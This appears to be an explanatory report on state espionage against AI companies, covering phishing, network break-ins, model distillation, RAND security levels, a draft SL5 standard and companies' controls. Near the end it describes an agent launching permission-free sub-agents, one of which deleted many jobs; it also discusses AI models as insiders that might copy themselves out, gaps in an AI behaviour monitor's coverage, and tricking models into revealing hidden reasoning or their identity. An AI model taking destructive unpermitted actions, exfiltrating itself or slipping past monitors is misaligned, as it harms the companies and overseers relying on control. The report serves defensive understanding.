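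Proofpoint said the latest campaign had fewer than ten targets. They included experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy, and the firm thought this suggested more interest in American policymaking than in stealing technology, according to NDTV Profit. One target, the former White House official Alex Engler, noticed small inconsistencies in the message from "Parker", asked others in the field, and worked out that it was fake. It is not publicly known whether the emails fooled any of the other targets.

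Proofpoint based its attribution on the malware, the internet infrastructure and the choice of targets. The choice of targets is the weakest evidence, since other governments also want to know Washington's plans for AI. China has consistently denied cyber-espionage, but it has a plausible motive. Export controls limit which chips Chinese laboratories can buy, and a think-tank analyst's mailbox may contain drafts and gossip from the officials who write the rules. A stolen mailbox would also help the group write a more convincing email to its next target.

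An earlier campaign came closer to AI companies' secrets. In May 2024, Proofpoint reported that a Chinese-speaking group had emailed malware to fewer than ten people connected to one leading American AI organisation, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* reports that the targets included OpenAI employees. That October, OpenAI confirmed that a suspected Chinese group had emailed its staff, posing as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem. The company said its defences had kept the emails out of corporate inboxes, but the group had also written to personal addresses.

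### Break-ins to company networks

The most frequently cited break-in at an AI company was probably not the work of a state. Early in 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their latest work and took details of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to be a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The New York Times made the break-in public in July 2024.

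The forum held algorithmic insights explained by the people who had them, so the loss may have been worse than its size suggests. After the break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to keep its secrets from China and other adversaries. OpenAI later fired him, saying he had leaked information. He said the dismissal was connected to his warnings, which the company denied. OpenAI never asked the FBI to investigate, so outsiders cannot check its view of who the hacker was. Even a private hacker could have sold the material to a government without OpenAI finding out.

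Microsoft is the clearest confirmed case of a state breaking into a company that builds AI. In January 2024 it disclosed that a group it links to Russia's foreign intelligence service had read the emails of senior leaders and of security and legal staff, after guessing the password of an old test account. The group later used what it found to reach some of Microsoft's source code. Microsoft thought the hackers had first been looking for what it knew about them, so AI was not the obvious target. But the same access could have helped someone seeking AI secrets, and Microsoft had overlooked the old account despite having one of the world's largest security teams.

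There seems to be no public confirmation that a state's hackers took secrets from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's AI division in 2025 or 2026. This is only slightly reassuring, because American companies have no general duty to announce the theft of a design. They generally have to tell people whose personal data they lose, and listed companies must disclose break-ins that matter to investors, but OpenAI's 15 months of silence were legal. A company may also fail to notice hackers who copy text and leave quietly.

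### Distillation

Companies that train a model on a stronger model's answers especially value the step-by-step reasoning the stronger model writes before answering, because it teaches the weaker model how to work through a problem as well as what to conclude. AI companies therefore often hide that reasoning or show only a summary.

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Anthropic said Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 670 per account, few enough for each to pass as an ordinary busy customer. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and tricking models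 into revealing proprietary information, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, wrote in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. American AI companies don't offer their services in China, so the Chinese companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They are also said to have bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. MiniMax allegedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming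 tool, for its own development and tried to trick it into believing that it was a MiniMax product.

The agencies published no logs or account records, and some of their details cannot be right as written. Their list of models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released R1 that January. It later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may just have the period wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and adapt for free, so it is unclear what Moonshot stole.

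The agencies also argue that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese AI development, but they have not shown this. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion distilled tokens would be a tiny share. They could still matter more than their volume suggests, because distilled answers mostly help in the last stage of training, where a small amount of good data can change a model a great deal. The agencies call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure is incomplete, but DeepSeek's own paper warned that it covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

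China's commerce ministry answered the next day that the accusations had no basis in evidence or law. It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused Washington of double standards because American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The comparison is only partly fair, because Chinese companies publish many of their models for others to download and build on, whereas the American companies' terms of use forbid customers from using the models' answers to build competing models. But the ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, as the US agencies concede.

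### Whether distillation is spying

In an April 2025 report, the House committee on China called DeepSeek a tool for "spying, stealing, and subverting" export controls, according to *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025). The spying accusation also concerned the data of the chatbot's users, which is separate from how DeepSeek trained its models.

The best argument for calling distillation spying is the deception involved. An ordinary customer doesn't need thousands of false accounts or a reseller that hides their country. Reasoning that a company conceals from its users is also much closer to a trade secret than the answers it sells them, so tricking a model into outputting its hidden reasoning is more plausibly theft than recording millions of normal answers.

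The main argument against calling this state espionage is that the evidence points to companies acting for themselves. State espionage requires a government, or someone working on its behalf, to do the collecting. The agencies wrote only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. In American intelligence reports that word normally means a probability of about 55 to 80 per cent, and a government can know about something without ordering it. It also has little need to order what its companies already want to do to compete.

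On present evidence, distillation is commercial copying that breaks the service's rules and helps a rival state. It would become state espionage if, say, a Chinese ministry chose the capabilities to copy or supplied the accounts. Whether it counts as espionage affects who should respond. An AI company can close accounts and sue over its terms of use, while an accusation of spying involves intelligence agencies and diplomats, and China has already responded to that accusation with a threat.

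### Cost, deniability and yield

| Route | Cost to the attacker | Deniability | What it can yield | Best public evidence at AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Befriending or paying staff | Months of an officer's time, plus gifts or fees | High, since a friendship or consulting job looks innocent | Insights, plans, advice on which secrets matter, sometimes a lasting insider | Google's conclusion about the woman at the gym |
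| Emails from impostors | Very low | Moderate, because reused tools and servers point to a group | Mailboxes, shared documents and passwords | The 2024 emails to OpenAI staff |
| Network break-ins | Low with a lucky password, very high against strong defences | Moderate, and better if nobody notices | Weights, code, data and internal discussions | Microsoft, though AI was not the apparent target |
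| Distillation | Probably under a million dollars for millions of answers | Low for the company, high for the state | Some of a model's abilities and reasoning | Anthropic's account figures |

A rough estimate of the cost of distillation is $480,000, assuming that each of the 16 million answers from Claude was about 2,000 tokens long and was billed at $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's longtime price for output from its mid-range models. Shared subscriptions would lower the cost, and long reasoning would raise it. Commercial phone spyware can cost several times as much, and distillation doesn't put an agent at risk of arrest.

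Of these routes, only a network break-in could directly give a foreign state the weights of a leading model. The weights are also the hardest thing to steal unnoticed, because the files are so large. Email is the easiest way to start, and a stolen password may be enough for a break-in. Both routes yield far more text than anyone can read, and the thief may not know which of a hundred experiments worked.

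Rebecca Krauthamer, who runs the security firm QuSecure, told CNN that hacking can steal information, but a human source can say which secrets matter and what the company is about to decide. Her comments are reported in Antena 3's Romanian article *Cel mai mare pericol pentru giganții tech nu sunt hackerii*. She sells protection against hackers, so she has no obvious reason to play down what they can do. The article also reports that French intelligence placed moles at IBM and Texas Instruments in the late 1980s to help a struggling French computer maker, so an ally may use insiders too.

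For a Chinese laboratory that wants its model to perform better on programming or mathematics, distillation is the obvious first choice. It is cheap and requires no spy service, and the worst likely outcome is that the laboratory loses its accounts. But the laboratory can't learn from the other model's answers how the developer trained it or which methods failed, and distillation depends on someone else's model being ahead. A state that wants its laboratories to take the lead would have to get that knowledge from a company's internal documents or staff.

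## How is protection against state spies measured?

Researchers grade an AI company's protection by the strongest attacker it ought to stop, because nobody can count the spies who tried to steal from the company and failed. The usual scale comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which dealt only with theft of the finished model. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights, and a separate group drafted a standard for its top level. A security level is closer to an organised summary of expert opinion than to a measurement, and the experts disagree most about state attackers.

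### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind them.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, and better hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone, or skilled groups on a low-priority target |
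| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with skills in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-backed groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

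The classes describe individual operations rather than the organisations behind them, so an intelligence agency can run a cheap email campaign that falls in OC2 and reserve OC5 operations for a few targets.

Besides more money, attackers at OC4 and OC5 have the state's help, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A state can also do more than its budget suggests because it reuses its tools. A method of breaking into iPhones may cost millions to develop, but a state that already has one can attack another phone for very little.

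Insiders are hard to place on the scale. RAND puts them in OC3 with criminal gangs because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures differ. The recorder at OpenAI was cheap enough for an OC1 budget, but whoever hid it could get into the building, which is more useful than most hacking tools. An insider backed by a foreign intelligence service is even harder to place, because the service may be spending an OC4 or OC5 budget. A company that can stop a disgruntled employee therefore can't assume it would stop one recruited by a state.

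### From attack routes to security levels

For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. From the interviews and published cases, it compiled 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, in nine groups that range from running malicious code to bribing staff. RAND included a method if someone had used it in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several of them confirmed cases that had never become public.

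The experts then scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. Each score represents the chance that a single operation using the route could succeed against an average technology company with ordinary security. Success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily obtaining them. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND published its own estimate of the central opinion rather than a true average. It disregarded any claim that a known case contradicted.

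The scores largely determine which defences each security level includes. If a route scores above 1 for OC3 but not for OC1 or OC2, the defence against it belongs in SL3. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for states, so a company needs to defend against them only if it aims for SL4 or SL5. RAND then adjusted the levels in further talks with the experts, partly so that several layers of defence would remain if one failed.

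SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as two-step login and regular updates. At SL2 the weights stay on servers and off laptops. SL3 is the first level designed to protect against insiders. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and guards regularly search for unauthorised devices where the weights are kept. SL4 requires four independent layers of security and moves critical protections into hardware, because software alone can't be trusted against a state. SL5 requires eight such layers and keeps weights that are not serving customers on a network with no outside connection.

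The definition of SL5, the highest level, is more tentative than that of SL4. An SL4 system can "likely" stop most standard operations by leading states, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of their top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible with existing technology and thought that some of the missing pieces might take about five years.

One of those pieces was a hardware device that could run a model without ever releasing its weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, still discusses such devices in terms of what they could do. It calls protecting weights from the strongest attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security.

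### Adding ideas to the scale

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five classes of attacker and built a parallel scale for insights, ISL1 to ISL5. They began with a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 experts, half of whom took part remotely and in their own time. Most were security specialists, while three had expertise in human intelligence and only one in AI research.

The experts gave yes-or-no answers on whether an attacker could use each route and whether defences could stop it. The researchers converted the combined answers into scores from 1 to 5 and compared the attackers' score with the defenders' to get a "gap score". For example, if a route scored 4 for feasibility and the defences at the matching level scored 2, the level was too weak. If the defences scored higher, the level demanded more than necessary. Interviews with eight experts and comments from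 attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, shaped the final version.

The result is a list of 44 attack routes. According to the researchers, 38 come from the 2024 report and six are new:

- drawing out secrets in conversation (elicitation)
- former employees, who take their knowledge with them
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hidden recorders and cameras inside it
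- reading over someone's shoulder
- poisoned training data that makes a model leak secrets later

The two lists share only about 30 entries, though, so more changed than "38 plus six" suggests. The newer list, for example, adds separate entries for seduction and for leaks through AI coding assistants, and drops password guessing and distillation.

Most of the six new routes capture what a person says or shows. Human intelligence was the experts' chief worry, and they rated it highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An amateur can't place an agent in an AI company but can chat to a researcher at a conference, where people are used to sharing ideas and may not know which details are secret. The weakest attackers could also use former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these routes depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's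 skill.

The evidence for hidden microphones comes from diplomatic history. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which American intelligence did not discover until 1952. In 2004 Australian agents posing as aid workers bugged the cabinet room of East Timor's government during negotiations over an oil treaty. Both operations gave a state access to conversations that its targets had no reason to write down, and executive meetings at AI companies are the same sort of target.

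### What the levels ask of devices and people

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means that no single person or device holds everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional data researcher, Dr Chen, who needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the choice of data. With no controls, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2 the head of the recipe team gives her a summary. At ISL3 the summary goes through a logged channel, and the first transfer between the two teams raises an alert. At ISL4 two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if the copy leaked. At ISL5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe. She sends her request through an administrative office, and two people hand over the answer on a removable drive.

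The table lists the main requirements for devices and people. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it and also assumes suitable protection for the weights.

| Level | Devices | People |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects attacks on computers that hold insights | Confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover insights |
| ISL2 | Central management of phones, laptops and tablets that can reach insights, with encryption and remote wiping; no secrets by text message or personal email | Sharing only with those who need to know; security training; a formal exit process; protection for whistleblowers |
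| ISL3 | No personal devices for AI research; no USB drives; limits on screenshots and copying; deep inspection of selected machines | Screening of new hires; software that flags unusual behaviour; random spot checks; a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment |
| ISL4 | No outside devices in secure rooms, including phones and wearables; no Wi-Fi; radio monitoring and network scans for hidden wireless equipment | Approval for foreign travel; disclosure of risky relationships; compulsory holidays; checks on leaving secure areas; remote work only from approved places |
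| ISL5 | Buildings that meet the US standard for rooms holding highly sensitive intelligence; insights never leave approved rooms and networks | Government-cleared staff or an equivalent; no remote work on insights; restricted travel; possibly housing on site; only one top compartment per person |

ISL1 and ISL2 cost little. ISL3 resembles what security-conscious defence contractors already do, and from ISL4 upwards the rules affect employees' private lives. Holidays are compulsory because a colleague who takes over someone's work may notice what that person was doing. The rule on relationships would probably cover a chief executive's affair, but only if the company applied it to the chief executive and the chief executive complied.

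The ISL4 methods for detecting hidden equipment, radio monitoring and network scans, find only devices that transmit or join the network. A recorder that just saves sound to a memory card could go unnoticed until somebody searched the room. A physical search is less sophisticated and belongs to a lower level, but OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room that way.

A company can aim for different levels on the two scales. It might choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights if it thinks that thieves mainly want the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't advise for or against this. Their levels describe what a company would probably need to protect a particular insight from a particular attacker, and they leave the company to decide which insights and attackers matter. Knowing that a company is at ISL2 therefore isn't enough to tell whether its choice was sensible or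 reckless.

### Weights against speech

A rough calculation shows why weights and ideas need different defences. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would fill a one-terabyte file. If somebody recorded 160 hours of conversation, about a month of full-time meetings, the recording would contain about 1.4 million words at 150 words a minute. The transcript would take up about 9 megabytes as plain text, and the audio about 2.3 gigabytes at a modest quality of 32 kilobits a second.

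| What the thief sends | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
| Sound of 160 hours of talk | 2.3 gigabytes | 3 minutes | 5 hours |
| Transcripts of the same talk | 9 megabytes | Less than a second | Just over a minute |

If a company slows its outgoing link from 100 megabits to one megabit a second, stealing the weights takes three months instead of one day, and someone has a fair chance of noticing in that time. The limit works even if nobody knows a theft is under way, provided that the hardware enforces it and a hacker can't switch it off. RAND includes such limits at SL4.

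The transcripts cross the same slow link in about a minute. To hold them back for 93 days, the company would have to cut the link to about nine bits a second, or roughly one letter a second, which is too slow for anyone to work over. A thief could also avoid the network by copying the text to a memory card, or by memorizing it if it is short enough.

Limits on outgoing data protect weights only if the company doesn't need to send out much else. A public chatbot that wrote a trillion tokens a day would send its users about four terabytes of text a day. If a thief could hide stolen data in one per cent of that text, stealing the one-terabyte file would take 25 days. The thief could also shrink the file by storing each weight in half a byte, which would halve all the times in the top row but make the model somewhat worse.

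This may explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about the limits in 2024. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would hardly disturb legitimate use, while others thought they would do little good and a lot of harm. Both views make sense, because the limits suit a research model used by a few hundred employees but not a chatbot with millions of customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme that checks how a model produces its answers. It aims to lengthen covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years, and so move a company from SL3 towards SL4.

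### A draft standard for the top level

RAND listed what an SL5 system might contain but didn't write rules that a company could follow. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of such rules, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security strategists founded a year earlier. The group plans to produce a technical standard and a roadmap, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. The security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it.

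The draft is a set of additions to the US government's general catalogue of security controls. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and getting chipmakers to design security features into their chips. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029 an AI company could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

Thiergart and colleagues consider a company where AI systems do most of the research and the best model is worth more inside the company than on sale. This avoids much of the problem with public chatbots, because such a model has few users and little needs to leave the building. The draft covers the model's weights, its inputs and outputs, and the research and software that would help a rival build a similar model. It also treats AI models as possible insiders that might try to copy themselves out, but has no measures specific to them yet.

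All work on the protected models takes place on a network with no connection to the internet. Within it, the weights are kept in sealed sections called weight enclaves, each in a single building. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and staff must move anything larger on encrypted drives. Only code that the company has tested and signed can run in an enclave. To reduce outgoing data, the enclave can remove the model's step-by-step reasoning before sending an answer.

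The calculation shows that the limit does not protect ideas, so the draft relies on secure areas and obligations on staff to protect them. Secure areas have no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and no windows if safety rules allow it. They are soundproofed and shielded against radio signals, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Jobs fall into five sensitivity levels, and the obligations increase with access. From the third level staff must report foreign contacts, from the fourth they must give notice of travel, and at the fifth some restrictions continue after they leave the company.

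Bringing a recorder like the one at OpenAI into a secure area would break these rules, but someone would still have to find it. A company that wants to protect only its model weights may adopt fewer physical measures than one that also wants to protect its ideas.

The draft doesn't specify how low the limit on outgoing data should be, because that depends on the size of the model. The rules may also make it impossible for companies to train one model across several sites. According to the draft, private background checks are probably not good enough against a state, and governments may have to help. It is also unclear how closely a company may monitor its staff under the privacy laws of California and Illinois.

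The biggest weakness may be that the company's own security chief certifies that its secure rooms meet the standard. Government facilities of this kind need official approval, whereas a security chief who answers to the chief executive may be under pressure to approve a room the company wants to use. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Using an outside inspector would be a simple improvement, though the company would have to trust the inspector with its secrets.

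### How far to trust a level

A good test of the levels would compare how often companies at SL2, SL3 and SL4 lost secrets to a state. Nobody has that data, because successful thefts stay hidden, so researchers rely on expert judgement instead. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concedes that scores based on known cases are therefore likely to underestimate what states can do.

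But parts of the method could be tested. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which friendly hackers tried to read sensitive information from screens and desks at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, about half of them in under 15 minutes. Similar exercises could show how often employees report suspicious strangers, or how long a hidden recorder stays in a meeting room before someone finds it. Publishing the results would give outsiders firmer evidence of a company's protection than a security level does.

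The scores for insights are harder to check than those for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full results, but that appendix is about compartmentalisation and contains no scores. Each score counts how many experts answered yes, so an attack that all of them consider possible but unlikely to succeed may get the top score. With so few experts, two or three changed votes could also shift a route's score noticeably.

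Another difficulty is that "likely" has no defined probability. Suppose an SL4 company stops 90 per cent of OC4 operations. If states try ten times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 65 per cent. Ten attempts over a few years is plausible, because leading states can each run more than 100 such operations a year and a top AI company is an obvious target. The 65 per cent figure assumes that the attempts are independent, which is the worst case, since a defence that stops one attack may stop the next in the same way. Even so, a company can be at SL4 and still expect to lose something.

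A security level also hides gaps, because the routes of attack are independent. A company can meet nearly every SL4 requirement and still lose its weights through a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server. The attacker classes may also be out of date. RAND defined them in 2024 by the number of people and months of work involved, but AI agents now do much of the work of finding and exploiting software flaws, so a lone hacker with $10,000 may be able to do what used to take a team. This matters less for spying through people, since befriending an engineer still takes time.

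Experts largely agree on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagree about the higher levels. In 2024 one of RAND's experts thought that SL3 would be enough against anyone, while another thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also said that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others said that such a drastic cut was unnecessary or impractical.

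Experts at the 2025 workshop disagreed about physical measures, such as soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the cost, while most from the intelligence services considered them essential against states. The intelligence veterans may know of cases they can't discuss, but they also come from organisations that don't have to compete for researchers or make a profit.

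The sceptics have a reasonable case about model weights, because a thief can't steal a terabyte of data through a microphone. The intelligence view is stronger for ideas, which can leak through any channel that carries speech. A soundproof room protects only the conversations held in it, so a company that builds one but lets its staff discuss the same work over dinner gets little of the protection while still accepting most of the inconvenience.

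## How do AI companies protect themselves, and how good is the protection?

The leading AI companies can probably stop most criminals from stealing their models, but not a capable state that makes the theft a priority. Anthropic says so in its own documents, which are mainly about model weights. Most public knowledge of how the companies protect conversations and ideas comes from journalists, former employees and the case against Alfozan.

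### Warnings and screening

Mint reports that OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use screen filters on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards when they finish in case a spy has recruited the kitchen or cleaning staff. The first two rules make it harder for a stranger to identify an employee or read their screen, and all three cost almost nothing. Trainers also warn about people who offer money, eavesdrop in cafés or attempt seduction. One of their stories is about a US diplomat in Russia who turned away a woman spies had sent to his hotel room, after which they sent another woman and then a young man.

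Anthropic and Google give similar warnings, and the Google engineer who met a suspicious stranger at his gym reported her. But training mostly helps people who want to do the right thing. Jinchao Wei, the sailor who sold ship manuals to China, had recently taken a course on recruitment attempts and still cooperated when someone tried to recruit him.

Key4biz reports that some companies have also discussed a cruder measure, no longer sending single men to international conferences. Such a rule would penalise people for their private lives, and it would not have covered Jensen Huang, who is married.

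Companies publish little about how they screen applicants, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) openly describes weak screening of contractors. Outside firms supply about 50,000 people who rate the answers of Anthropic's models. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, many of these firms had no screening that could stop even an unsophisticated wrongdoer, who could probably have got a job at one of them before April 2026.

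That April, contractors at a data-labelling firm exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key also gave them access to Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes after an outsider reported it. The contractors did not reach model weights or customer data, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a cybersecurity blog. But two weeks of access would help anyone trying to distil the model, and a state could have placed someone at such a firm much more easily than at Anthropic.

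Companies are also vulnerable when employees leave. After Google cut off Linwei Ding's access, he still had his work laptop and deleted thousands of files from it. Google could easily have collected the laptop straight away. But exit procedures can't stop researchers from remembering training methods after they leave.

### Rooms and phones

OpenAI was using fingerprint scans at its offices by July 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats*. Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* describes how a camera filmed Alfozan in 2026 inside an executive conference room that he had no clearance to enter. It is unclear whether the room's door had a scanner.

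The physical search worked better. Security staff found the recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, two days after someone installed it. If a company searches a room at regular intervals, a hidden device will stay there for half the interval on average, which is three and a half days with weekly searches and about two weeks with monthly ones. Searches take some of the security team's time but hardly disturb anyone else.

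A search doesn't help against an employee who records a meeting on their own phone or laptop, as Alfozan may have done. Anthropic allows only approved, company-managed devices to log in to systems that hold weights. This keeps a hacked personal phone away from the weights, but the phone could still pick up a conversation. Companies could ban phones from certain rooms, but employees would find that annoying, and it would protect only what they say there.

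TechRadar reports that while OpenAI was developing o1, a model it released in 2024, only approved staff could discuss the project in shared office areas. Such a rule can prevent careless talk, but it can't stop someone who deliberately breaks it.

### Controls on weights

Anthropic protects its strongest models under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which is different from RAND's SL3. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten controls on model weights and the purpose of each. The costs and weaknesses in the table are inferences.

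| Control | What it is meant to stop | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the speed of outgoing data | Someone copying files of several terabytes unnoticed | Short texts still get out |
| Approval of access by a second employee | A lone insider, or a thief with one stolen account | Waiting; approvers who stop paying attention |
| Only approved software on staff devices | Malicious programs | Researchers wait for new tools |
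| Hardware login keys | Fake login pages | Very small |
| Only approved devices can log in to systems with weights | Stolen passwords, hacked personal computers | Less freedom to work from anywhere |
| No saving of weights to outside cloud storage | Uploads to a private account | Small, since few people need to do it |
| Hourly login for powerful cloud accounts | Use of stolen login sessions | Interruptions |
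| Separate networks for more and less sensitive work | A hacker moving from a minor system to an important one | Sharing data takes longer |
| Central logs with automatic alerts | Unusual behaviour that nobody would otherwise notice | False alarms |
| Sensitive operations only from approved network locations | A thief using stolen logins from elsewhere | Harder remote work |

Hardware keys are probably the best value. They work only at the real web address, so they would not have worked on the fake login window that got past one-time codes in the 2026 campaign against AI policy experts.

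The protection from requiring a second person's approval depends on how carefully that person checks each request. Anthropic's staff have become less careful when approving commands for its programming tool, Claude Code, because almost every command is harmless. That check seems weak against even simple attempts to disguise a harmful command. Requests for access to weights are rarer and more serious, so approvers may check them more carefully.

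In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Over the next few months it set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, cut the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, and retired old systems. It reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some researchers also left their usual work, and most new product features were delayed. By early summer, most teams had met the targets for returning to their normal jobs.

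Other companies have published goals more often than lists of controls. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended protection at around SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological or cyber attacks, and around SL4 for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework called for stronger security around more dangerous models but did not use RAND's scale. xAI aimed to stop motivated thieves who do not work for a state. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves the company wide discretion.

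### Keeping ideas to those who need them

In 2025 OpenAI expanded its use of "information tenting", in which only staff formally admitted to a project may see or discuss it. It also moved sensitive work to offline systems and began blocking unapproved outside connections. Tenting protects against both insiders and elicitation because staff can't reveal what they don't know. Tenting also frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

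Former employees describe a much more open company. Anybody who could access OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (November 2026), which drew on five people familiar with the company's practices. Staff had been raising such concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. OpenAI replied that it is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security.

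The two accounts may describe different years, or OpenAI may have put only its most secret projects in tents and left the rest of its code open. Leaving that code open would be a serious gap, because an algorithmic insight can be a few lines of code. NDTV reports that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security in August 2026, which suggests it thought its defences needed work.

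Internal AI tools make loose access controls more dangerous because employees can find sensitive documents without knowing where to look. NDTV reports that Alfozan used a tool meant for OpenAI's staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. A company that gives such a tool access to everything has in effect abandoned need-to-know restrictions, unless the tool answers each employee only from documents that the employee is allowed to open.

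### Monitoring staff and their AI agents

Anthropic's security team monitors servers and staff computers for outside attackers and malicious insiders. The company also uses AI to check how its own models behave when staff use them, mainly to catch misbehavior by the models. The same checks could catch an insider who told an AI agent to collect files.

In February 2026 the AI monitor covered more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's employees and at least 10 per cent of the code edits and commands that Claude Code made for them. It raised about 10,000 alerts a week. Another model filtered out common false alarms, and a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. In staged tests the monitor caught at least 91 per cent of attacks.

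That catch rate applies only to what the monitor checks. By August, according to ai.rud.is, it checked a quarter of the consequential actions of common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of most other internal traffic in which models used tools. If an insider made 100 suspicious requests in that other traffic, and the monitor picked requests at random and recognised nine in ten of the suspicious ones it checked, it would have about a one in six chance of catching at least one.

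Anthropic's August report describes an incident involving an employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that could act without asking permission, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed because of the damage, so a spy's agent that copied files without deleting anything could have escaped notice altogether.

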